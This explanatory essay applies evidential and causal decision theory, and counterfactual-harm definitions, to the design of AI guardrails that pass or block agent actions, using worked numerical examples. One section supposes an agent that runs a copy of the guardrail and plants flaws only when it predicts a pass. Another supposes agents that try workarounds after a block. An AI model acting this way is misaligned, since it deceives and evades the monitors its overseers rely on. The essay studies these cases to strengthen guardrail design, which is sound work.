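For most guardrails, evidential and causal decision theory imply the same verdict on a proposed action. They disagree about whether a decision-maker should treat its own choice as evidence about facts that the choice cannot affect. A guardrail chooses only whether to pass or block the action, and its verdict normally provides no evidence beyond the inputs that produced it. The agent's proposal is one of those inputs, so the guardrail can use it as evidence under either theory. The theories can still disagree if several copies of a guardrail tend to reach the same verdict, or if the agent predicts the verdict before making its proposal.

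### Two kinds of expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Both theories recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses

EU(A) = Σ_i P(S_i | A) U(A & S_i),

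where A is the act and the S_i are the possible states of the world. P(S_i | A) is the probability of a state given that the decision-maker does A, whether or not the act influences that state.

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, replaced P(S_i | A) with the probability of the statement "if I did A, S_i would happen". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory on such statements. But it may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it, so other versions of causal decision theory avoid these statements. Brian Skyrms's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, lists the possible combinations, K, of all the factors the decision-maker cannot influence. It calculates the act's expected utility for each K and averages the results using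 P(K), the decision-maker's current probability for K, instead of P(K | A). David Lewis's version is similar, but each K is a complete account of how the things the decision-maker cares about depend on its acts.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) expresses both theories in terms of a hidden state s that affects the act a and its outcome. The evidential formula weights each hidden state by P(s | a), as the conditional estimate of harm does, and the causal formula weights it by P(s), as the interventional estimate does. If harm has utility −1 and everything else has utility 0, each theory's expected utility is the negative of the corresponding estimate.

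### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that they would take both. The person knows all this.

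*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, considers someone who is 95% confident that the million is there if they take one box, and 5% confident if they take both. Evidential theory then recommends taking one box. Causal theory uses the same probability, p, for both options, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking both is then better by $1,000, whatever p is.

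In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10. In the lecture notes, the probability of cancer is 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who does not. Evidential theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Causal theory uses the same probability of cancer, q, for both options, so it recommends smoking.

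| | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 950,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Take both boxes | 51,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Smoke | −7 | 1 − 10q |
| Do not smoke | −2 | −10q |

The gene is a hidden confounder, like the missing fresh copy in the backup example. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to advise against smoking in this case. Opinion on Newcomb's problem, however, is divided. In a 2009 survey of philosophers cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

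### Good news and good results

The main objection to evidential theory is that it recommends acts because they are evidence of good outcomes, even when they don't cause anything good. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act, since the act changes the evidence but not the facts. The lecture notes make the same point with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so someone who takes only one box acts against advice they know a better-informed person would give.

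Defenders of evidential theory reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that those who took both boxes never had a million to take, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. The lecture notes compare this to a choice between two buttons labelled "blonde" and "dark". Blonde people get a million for pressing "blonde", and dark-haired people get a thousand for pressing "dark". Most people who press "blonde" get rich, but dark-haired people would gain nothing by pressing it.

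Lewis nevertheless called the argument a standoff. A causal theorist can say that the predictor rewards irrationality. An evidential theorist can't accept this description, because a reliable predictor who announces a large reward for a choice makes that choice rational by evidential standards. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the matter. Causal theorists concede that it would be rational to become a person who takes one box, if one could do so before the prediction.

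Arif Ahmed's book defending evidential theory adds cases in which causal theory seems to recommend a guaranteed loss. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Weirich, 2015), a review of the book, describes a choice between two bets on a proposition P. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past causes Alice to take the second bet. If past causes determine her choice, she loses $1 by taking the first bet, because P is then false, and wins $1 by taking the second, because P is then true. Causal theory still recommends the first bet, because it is $9 better whether P is true or false. Causal theorists accept this result and compare it to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

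In another of Ahmed's cases, a person chooses whether to take only an opaque box or to take an empty transparent box as well. The opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before opening it, the person bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if mistaken, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if mistaken. Someone who follows causal decision theory may take both boxes and bet that the prediction was right, which always yields $25 in total. Taking only the opaque box and betting that the prediction was wrong always yields $75. Weirich replies that people control each choice directly but a series of choices only indirectly, so a theory can judge choices one at a time without ranking whole series in the same way.

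### Knowing one's own motives

Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory, properly applied, does not recommend giving up smoking. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, maintains that it gives the same advice as causal theory in all the supposed counterexamples. If the gene causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has the evidence that they probably carry the gene. Acting on the desire adds nothing:

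P(gene | desire, smoke) = P(gene | desire, do not smoke).

The probability of cancer is then the same for both options, and evidential theory recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" of desire, and say that the desire screens off the gene from the choice.

The defence assumes that the gene works through desire and that people know their own desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene also affects whether someone who intends to smoke does so. Ahmed replied that the person's real choice is then whether to try to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. The assumption of self-knowledge is harder to defend. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* describes people who cannot tell how strong their desire to smoke is and believe that the gene makes that desire irresistible. Not smoking would then be strong evidence that they lack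 the gene, so evidential theory again recommends against smoking.

The defence can also fail in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Simon Huttegger used a model of deliberation to reconcile the two theories in this problem, but found that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the person decides than the person does.

### Choices that undermine themselves

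Jeffrey tried to bring evidential theory closer to causal theory by adding a test he called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility once the decision-maker assumes they have decided on it. Taking both boxes passes this test, but taking one box fails because a person who has decided on it expects the million to be there and would gain another $1,000 by taking both.

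Sometimes no option passes. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death is good at predicting where he will be at midnight. Deciding on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other. He can avoid this problem by tossing a coin, if Death cannot predict how it will land.

Andy Egan used similar cases against causal theory in 2007. In one that Joyce (2012) discusses, someone considers shooting a despot but may have a brain lesion that makes people both shoot and miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. If the person puts the probability of the lesion at 0.1, the causal expected utility of shooting is 10 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 6, so causal theory recommends it. But if four fifths of those who shoot have the lesion, then after deciding to shoot, the person should expect 10 × 0.2 − 30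 × 0.8 = −22.

Joyce and other causal theorists reply that the person should consider what their own inclination reveals before deciding. As they become more inclined to shoot, the probability of the lesion rises, and when it reaches 0.25 the two options are equally good. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan's verdict relies on a different description of the situation from the one causal theory evaluates, but accepts that causal theory can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as one has decided on them. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that such examples add nothing to the case against causal theory beyond what Newcomb's problem already provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats how to choose when no option is ratifiable, or when several are, as an open problem.

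### Whose decision is it?

These philosophers wrote about people choosing their own acts. Applying their theories to guardrails is an inference from their definitions. The guardrail examples below use made-up numbers.

A guardrail chooses only whether to allow an action that the agent has already chosen. If the guardrail were choosing the action itself, an evidential guardrail would use P(H | a, c), a causal one would use P(H | do(a), c), and the choice between them would depend on which theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

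Causal theory lets the guardrail consider why the agent made the proposal, because P(K) in Skyrms's formula takes account of everything the decision-maker has observed, including what others have chosen. In the earlier upload example, a guardrail that has seen the proposal therefore gets the same probabilities of harm under causal and evidential theory, about 0.61 for passing the upload and zero for blocking it. The interventional estimate of 0.045 would be right for a guardrail that uploaded packages on its own initiative.

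The release rule in LawZero's design avoids this confusion because it applies the do-operator to the system's own decision to release or withhold an answer.

### Why both theories rank pass and block alike

Let x stand for all the guardrail's inputs, including the context and the agent's proposal, and let D be its verdict. Suppose that the verdict depends only on x, apart perhaps from a coin toss unconnected with anything else, and that the rule producing it is known. Once x is fixed, the hidden situation U makes no difference to the verdict:

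P(D = d | x, u) = P(D = d | x).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(u | x, D = d) = P(D = d | x, u) P(u | x) / P(D = d | x) = P(u | x).

So someone who already has the inputs learns nothing more about the hidden situation from the verdict. The evidential probability of harm after verdict d is therefore

P(H | x, D = d) = Σ_u P(H | x, u, d) P(u | x) = P(H | x, do(D = d)),

which is also the causal one. The same argument works for expected utility, so the theories agree even if blocking has costs of its own. The proposal still counts as evidence through P(u | x).

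This is the tickle defence with the guardrail's inputs in place of the desire. Its assumption of self-knowledge is easier to meet here, because a designer can find out which inputs reach the code that issues the verdict, whereas people may be mistaken about their motives. But the estimate must use all of those inputs. Suppose a guardrail estimates harm from a summary of the agent's transcript, while a separate filter reads the full transcript and can also block the action. A pass then means that the filter found nothing wrong, which cannot be known from the summary alone.

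The choice in the formula must also be the verdict, not the execution that follows. If the storage system sometimes refuses to delete a backup that has no fresh copy, a completed deletion is evidence that a copy exists, but a verdict of "pass" is not. Ahmed's distinction between smoking and trying to smoke applies here, because a pass allows the deletion but does not guarantee it. The guardrail should therefore estimate the harm that follows a pass, including the cases where the storage system refuses.

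If a fixed rule always blocks an input x, P(D = pass | x) is zero, so the evidential estimate for passing is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem in their models by giving every action a probability above zero in every hidden state. A guardrail could do the same by reversing a small random fraction of its verdicts.

### Copies of the same guardrail

The argument above assumes that the guardrail's rule is known. But if the estimate leaves open which verdict the rule will produce, and something else in the world depends on the same rule, the verdict can be evidence about that other thing.

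Other copies of the guardrail are one example. Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that Newcomb's problem does not require a prediction, only that someone similar faces the same choice. A replica could even be a pattern of bits in a computer. The similarity can be slight, since with a thousand dollars and a million at stake, the theories disagree once the average probability of deciding alike exceeds 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that the decisions of agents running the same source code are logically connected.

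Suppose two companies run the same guardrail, and at the same moment an agent in each proposes a large transfer over a shared network. Each guardrail counts only harm to its own company. Blocking the transfer adds 0.01 to the probability of harm, because of the delay. If the other company's transfer goes ahead, the load on the network adds 0.20. The probability of harm to the first company is then:

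| | Other copy blocks | Other copy passes |
|---|---|---|
| This copy passes | 0 | 0.20 |
| This copy blocks | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Causal theory recommends passing, because it reduces the risk by 0.01 whatever the other copy does. If the copies reach the same verdict 95% of the time, the evidential estimates of the risk are 0.19 for passing and 0.02 for blocking, so evidential theory recommends blocking. By Lewis's formula, the theories recommend different actions whenever the chance of a match is above 0.525.

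A designer can remove this disagreement by making each guardrail count harm to both companies. Passing then raises one company's risk by 0.20 and lowers the other's by 0.01, so blocking is the better choice under both theories.

Counting shared harm is not always enough. Suppose two servers hold the only two copies of some data, and an agent on each server proposes to delete its copy. Copies of the same guardrail review the two deletions, and the data are lost only if both pass. If each guardrail puts the probability that the other will pass its deletion at 0.05, the causal estimate of harm from passing is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1. Both guardrails therefore pass the deletions, and the data are lost. The evidential estimate is 0.95 if there is a 95% chance that the two verdicts match. Neither verdict is ratifiable under the causal calculation, because deciding to pass is evidence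 that the other guardrail will pass too, and deciding to block is evidence that passing would have been safe.

The designer can avoid this dispute by choosing the rule in advance. That choice causes every copy's verdict, so all the consequences count under both evidential and causal decision theory. Under either theory, the designer should reject a rule that passes on both servers. The designer should also prefer a rule that passes only on the server with the lower number to one that always blocks, since it frees some space and keeps the data. Causal theorists similarly concede that it is rational to become a person who takes one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends a third theory, functional decision theory, under which a decision-maker chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. A guardrail following this theory would do at runtime roughly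 what the designer does in advance.

### An agent that predicts the verdict

An agent that predicts the guardrail's verdict creates a problem closer to Newcomb's original. Suppose an agent has a copy of the guardrail and runs it before proposing to upload a package. The agent plants a flaw in the package if it predicts a pass, but leaves the package clean if it predicts a block, because staff inspect whatever the guardrail blocks. The guardrail cannot distinguish a flawed package from a clean one. The agent's prediction is right 98% of the time, and uploading a flawed package causes harm with probability 0.9.

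The evidential estimate for passing is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The causal estimate depends on how likely a flaw seems before the verdict. If the guardrail has blocked every such package so far, inspections will have found flaws in only 2% of them, and the causal estimate is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. A guardrail that relied on this figure would start passing the packages, and the agent, running its copy of the guardrail, would start planting flaws.

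This case has the same structure as Egan's because the choice is evidence about its own consequences. A causal theorist could reply, as Joyce does to Egan, that the guardrail should raise its probability of a flaw as it comes closer to passing. At a threshold of 0.1, neither verdict is then ratifiable, because passing is too dangerous once the guardrail has settled on passing, and blocking is unnecessary once it has settled on blocking.

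Randomly reversing individual verdicts would not reveal the danger. Suppose the designer secretly picks one in a hundred of the guardrail's block verdicts at random and lets those uploads through. Only about 1.8% of them would cause harm, because the agent had prepared for a block. That figure is correct for a surprise pass, but much too low for a guardrail whose rule is to pass such uploads. Randomising the verdict removes ordinary hidden confounding, but it doesn't change what the agent predicts. To measure the effect of the rule, the designer would have to randomise the rule itself, giving some agents a guardrail that passes such uploads and letting them predict that it will.

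Most confounding in a guardrail's records does not involve predictions of this kind. The operators who checked for a fresh copy responded to the state of the storage system, not to a prediction of the guardrail's decision. In *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*, Talbott (1987) argues that the two theories, properly qualified, diverge only when someone predicts the decision, and not when a common cause influences it. An agent might be able to predict a guardrail's verdict if it had the guardrail's code or had seen enough of its past verdicts. Everitt and colleagues point out that access to source code makes AI systems unusually predictable, and that a predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough.

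### Effects on later proposals

Agents also react to verdicts they have already received, which is an ordinary causal effect. Suppose a command would cause harm with probability 0.08 if it went ahead. If the guardrail blocks it, the agent tries a workaround half the time, and the workaround evades the guardrail and causes harm with probability 0.3. The probability of harm after a block is then 0.15. If H includes harm from later actions in the same task, both theories favour passing the command, even though blocking it would remove the immediate risk.

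Stalnaker noted that the link between an act and an outcome can be partly causal and partly not, and that the two parts may reinforce each other or cancel out. Randomising the guardrail's verdicts can separate them. If the agent proposes different actions after randomly chosen blocks than after randomly chosen passes, the verdicts caused the difference. The agent's prediction of a verdict cannot cause it, because the agent makes that prediction before its proposal, and the verdict is drawn at random afterwards. An agent that keeps working with the same guardrail may come to both respond to past verdicts and predict the next one, since the blocks that change its proposals also give it the data for prediction.

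## Harm compared with what?

A guardrail that blocks an action because harm often follows it can increase harm if harm is even more likely without the action. To say that an action causes harm is to compare the probability of harm with the action to the probability without it. The conditional and interventional estimates each give only the probability with the action. Leaving out the comparison matters most when an agent acts because something has already gone wrong.

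### Shutting down a server during an intrusion

Suppose an agent can shut down a server when it suspects an intrusion. Harm is the loss of customer data. The guardrail cannot see whether an intrusion is under way. The numbers are made up:

| | Intrusion | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the situation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the agent proposes a shutdown | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Probability of harm with a shutdown | 0.3 | 0.01 |
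| Probability of harm if the server keeps running | 0.9 | 0.005 |

In 10,000 situations the agent proposes 980 shutdowns, 800 of them during an intrusion. If they all go ahead, the probability of harm is

(800 × 0.3 + 180 × 0.01) / 980 ≈ 0.247.

This is also the conditional estimate from the agent's own records. With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail blocks the shutdown. But if the server keeps running in the same 980 situations, the probability of harm is

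(800 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.005) / 980 ≈ 0.736.

Blocking every shutdown would roughly double the total number of harms in the 10,000 situations, from 466 to 945.

The interventional estimate for a shutdown is 0.039, so a guardrail that uses it makes the right decision here, but only because intrusions are rare. If an intrusion were under way half the time, the estimate would be 0.155 and the guardrail would block the shutdown, even though leaving every server running would carry a risk of about 0.45.

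Adding a comparison helps only if both sides of it cover the same situations. In the agent's records, harm follows 24.7% of shutdowns and only 2.5% of the cases without one. Shutdowns look ten times as dangerous as leaving the server running, because hardly any of the servers left running were under attack. There are two valid comparisons. Over all situations, a shutdown lowers the risk from 0.0945 to 0.039. Over the situations in which the agent proposes one, it lowers the risk from 0.736 to 0.247. A guardrail needs the second comparison, which applies the earlier formula for proposed actions twice, once with the proposed action and once with a default action, d:

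p₁ = P(H | A′ = a, do(A = a), c) and p₀ = P(H | A′ = a, do(A = d), c).

If the agent's shutdowns have always gone ahead, p₀ cannot be read from its records, but it can be calculated as in the casino example. Solving 0.0945 = 0.098p₀ + 0.902 × 0.0248 gives p₀ = 0.736.

### Absolute and relative rules

An absolute rule blocks an action if p₁ is too high. A difference rule blocks it if p₁ − p₀ is too high. The rule in LawZero's design uses the increase in log-odds, logit p₁ − logit p₀. The next table applies thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 1 respectively to the shutdown and two other invented actions:

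| Action | p₀ | p₁ | Absolute rule | Difference rule | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the server | 0.736 | 0.247 | 0.247, block | −0.489, pass | −2.14, pass |
| Edit the settings of a reliable power controller | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001, pass | 0.000099, pass | 4.61, block |
| Update an unreliable web service | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25, block | 0.05, block | 0.29, pass |

The difference rule and the log-odds rule rank the last two actions in opposite orders. A million edits to the power controller would cause about 99 additional harms, and a million updates to the web service would cause 50,000. If the harms are equally serious, the difference rule ranks the actions correctly, because p₁ − p₀ is the expected number of additional harms per action. The log-odds rule ranks the edit as worse because the edit makes harm a hundred times as likely.

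That reaction is useful when H is a rare catastrophe. A difference threshold of 0.01 would allow an action that raised the risk of catastrophe from one in a million to nine in a thousand. A designer could set a much lower difference threshold for catastrophes, but a log-odds threshold adapts to the baseline automatically. However, it depends on very small probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the baseline risk for the power controller were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the increase in log-odds would be 2.3 instead of 4.6. It could take millions of observations to distinguish the two baselines.

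To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with fixed limits. The choice of limit affects which risks the guardrail can detect. If the lower limit were 0.001, both probabilities for the power controller would count as 0.001 and the increase would be zero. The LawZero rule also counts any reduction in harm as zero, so it cannot show which of two remedies is better.

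Both relative rules can let risk build up if each action becomes part of the baseline for the next. Fifty actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.1 would increase the risk from 0.01 to 0.60, although each increase would be below a threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, measured against a policy of never answering. They suggest dividing this limit among the individual releases as a risk budget, but leave the method to later work.

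### When doing nothing is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 5.10 of the LawZero paper that withholding an answer is not always safe. They say that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy to use when the proposed action looks riskier.

For the server, the default might be to disconnect it from the network but leave it running. Suppose this leads to harm with probability 0.1 during an intrusion and 0.006 otherwise. Then p₀ is about 0.083 when the agent proposes a shutdown. The shutdown lowers the risk by 0.489 compared with doing nothing, but raises it by 0.164 compared with disconnecting the server. A guardrail that can disconnect the server should do so instead of allowing the shutdown. If the guardrail can only block, using disconnection as the baseline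 would be a serious mistake, because the server would stay connected and running, with a risk of 0.736. The default in the formula should be whatever happens after a block, including anything the agent tries next.

A default can also be based on what people are entitled to expect, which may differ from what would happen after a block. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) suggests measuring harm by comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. An appendix contrasts a doctor who fails to give a required treatment with a passer-by who has no duty to treat. The doctor's default is to treat and the passer-by's is not to, so only the doctor harms the patient, even though neither of them gave the treatment.

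The default also determines whether a guardrail can itself do harm. If the baseline is doing nothing, blocking the shutdown counts as harmless by definition. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the predictions experts make with a decision support system to those they would have made alone. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with it. The equivalent for a guardrail is to count the cases where the agent would have avoided harm if the guardrail had not intervened.

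### Counterfactual harm

Two actions can have the same p₁ and p₀ but harm different numbers of people. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it. They make up 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first treatment.

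Their definition compares the outcome, y, with the outcome that the same person would have had under the default action:

h(a, c, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_d = y* | a, c, y) max{0, U(d, c, y*) − U(a, c, y)}.

Here Y_d is the outcome under the default action, y* is one of its possible values, and U is the person's utility. Only default outcomes that would have been better than the actual outcome count towards harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. For a yes-or-no harm, the expected value of h before the action is the probability that harm would occur with the action but not with the default.

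Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility. The first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both raise expected utility by 0.3. To favour the first treatment, Richens and colleagues subtract a further λ times the expected harm from this figure, where λ measures how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm.

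Even a perfect experiment cannot measure this kind of harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest limits that such data allow. With no other information about the patients, the share harmed lies between

max{0, P(survive | do(no treatment)) − P(survive | do(treatment))}

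and

min{P(survive | do(no treatment)), P(die | do(treatment))},

which is between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments. Kallus proves that the share can be determined exactly only in special cases, such as when the outcome of one option is certain for every kind of patient.

Information about each case can narrow the limits. In the server example, a trial that randomly blocked proposed shutdowns would show that they reduce harm by 0.489 on average, but between 0% and 24.7% of them could still cause a loss that would not otherwise have happened. If the trial also recorded whether there was an intrusion in each case, the range would narrow to 0.1% to 8.3%.

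Richens and colleagues get exact figures by assuming no hidden confounding and a known structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on its causes and on random influences. This lets them infer the random influences from what happened, change the action and recalculate the outcome. They apply this method to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. A slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduces estimated harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The trials support the estimates of each dose's average effect, but the 90% figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

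Another example shows why avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. An AI assistant manages an investment for Alice and finds a trade that would add $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses this trade. If it is averse enough to risk, it shrinks or cancels her investment instead, treating losses from the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never reduces her expected return.

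Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on observed outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a system trained on it favour an action that causes more counterfactual harm than an alternative with at least as much utility, even if the system were retrained after the change. This result matters only to someone who accepts their definition of harm and thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

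*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. For example, if a third treatment saves 25% of all patients and kills none, it scores 0.25 with λ = 1, while the treatment that saves 40% and kills 10% scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The rule picks the third treatment, even though 75% of patients survive with it and 80% would survive with the other. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), part of a later exchange with Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that counterfactual and experiment-based analyses lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

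A guardrail whose only purpose is to reduce the number of harms therefore doesn't need to estimate counterfactual harm. It can use p₁ − p₀, which a trial can measure. Counterfactual harm becomes relevant if the designer would accept more harm overall to cause less of it.

### Default utility instead of default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that comparing an action with a default action can miss harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor's action may itself be the default, so the comparison finds no harm. They instead compare the outcome with a default utility, the level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some available alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

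Their test for causation can hold some facts fixed at their actual values while varying the action. In one example, a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. The same problem arises for a guardrail when an agent proposes to delete files that another program is about to delete anyway. Then p₁ and p₀ are equal, so both relative rules allow the deletion. A designer who wants to block it needs an absolute rule or a direct ban.

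Whether an action strictly harms someone also depends on which alternatives were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. If the car could also have alerted Bob, who would then have avoided both crashes, it strictly harmed him. The shutdown example has the same structure, and disconnecting the server is the third option.

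The two accounts also disagree about the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and include each treatment among the alternatives to the other. The first treatment then harms the 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived with the second, and the second harms the 20% it kills. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be better than giving them the second treatment. This follows if the doctor aims only to minimise harm. Under the rule from Richens and colleagues, which also counts benefits, the second treatment is better than none unless λ exceeds 3.

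In reply, *Counterfactual harm* argues in an appendix that the definition from Beckers and colleagues finds harm where there is none. In its example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him. For software, a default action is usually easier to specify than a level of well-being, and it also determines what the guardrail does after a block.

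### Braking as the default

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses counterfactual harm to train simulated vehicles by reinforcement learning. The usual method penalises a vehicle for breaking a safety constraint and raises the penalty until the violations stop. If a vehicle starts so close to an obstacle that it cannot avoid a crash, the penalty can keep rising and make training unstable. *Do No Harm* instead penalises only the violation beyond what would have happened under a default policy, which mainly brakes.

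The harm constraint compares the learned policy with braking under the same random disturbances. If the policy only had to cause no more violations than braking does on average, it could offset new crashes in some conditions with improvements in others. A simulator makes the comparison possible because it can replay a situation with a different action, which no experiment on real patients can do. The same comparison may be possible for agents that work in software sandboxes if the designer can restore an earlier state and repeat every random event.

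In a test with a rover on a track with uncertain grip, the version that penalised the probability of harm did worse than braking in 2% of runs, compared with 6% and 9% for two earlier methods. In a test of parking a lorry with a trailer, the best version penalised the amount of harm and did worse than braking in 11% of runs, compared with 18% and 20% for the earlier methods. The extra simulation increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry.

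Vaskov and colleagues chose a default action rather than a default utility because the utility would have to be calculated from the vehicle's dynamics. They designed their defaults by hand, and better ones could, for example, steer away from obstacles. A weak default makes the constraint more lenient, because a crash that braking could not prevent doesn't count against the vehicle even if steering could have prevented it.

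### Did the action cause this harm?

After an incident, an investigator may want to know whether an action that the guardrail allowed was to blame. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both the action and the harm did happen. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm. Without confounding,

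PN ≥ 1 − P(H | no action) / P(H | action),

so a doubled risk means that PN is at least one half. This is only a lower limit, so PN can exceed one half even if the risk increases by less.

In the agent's records, harm is about ten times as common after a shutdown as without one. The formula would imply that the shutdown was to blame for at least 90% of the losses that followed one. But the formula does not apply, because intrusions cause both shutdowns and losses. Tian and Pearl give a lower limit that allows for confounding by combining records with experimental results:

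PN ≥ max{0, [P(H) − P(H | do(no action))] / P(action and H)}.

For the shutdown, the fraction is (0.0466 − 0.0945) / 0.0242, which is negative, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 1. Even with unlimited records and a perfect experiment, the investigator could not tell whether shutdowns caused all of these losses or none.

Finding out whether there was an intrusion would help much more. The probability that the shutdown was to blame is at most one third if there was an intrusion and at least one half if there wasn't. Even partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this by ruling out combinations of outcomes that the known part of the structure does not allow.

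## What changes when a model must predict the steps that follow an action?

Most serious harm takes more than one step. For example, an agent might copy a database and later send it somewhere, or delete one backup and then another. To estimate the harm that follows an action, a guardrail therefore has to predict what the agent will do next and how the world will respond. The action is evidence about both. It is misleading evidence about the world if the guardrail assumes that the agent knew what a human operator would have known. But it is also evidence about the agent's aims, which shape its later steps.

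### What a language model estimates

Many guardrails leave this prediction to a language model, which learns from text to assign a probability to each next word given the words so far. Let θ stand for whatever the author of a text knew or intended but did not write down, and x for the text so far. The model's prediction is then, in effect,

P(next | x) = Σ_θ P(next | θ, x) P(θ | x).

Every action in x changes P(θ | x). A command typed mostly by careful administrators makes it more probable that a careful administrator is at work, and therefore that a backup exists and somebody will check the result. The estimate is thus conditional for the follow-up as well as for the action.

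In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), even networks with 4,051 parameters learned to use some words in a sequence as evidence about a hidden cause when predicting the others. Such an inference is sound if the text's author knew the hidden cause θ and acted on it, but it fails if the author is an agent without that knowledge.

### Delusions in sequence models

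*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the failure with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but omit the prize's location. The model forecasts the expert's results perfectly because the expert finds the prize every time.

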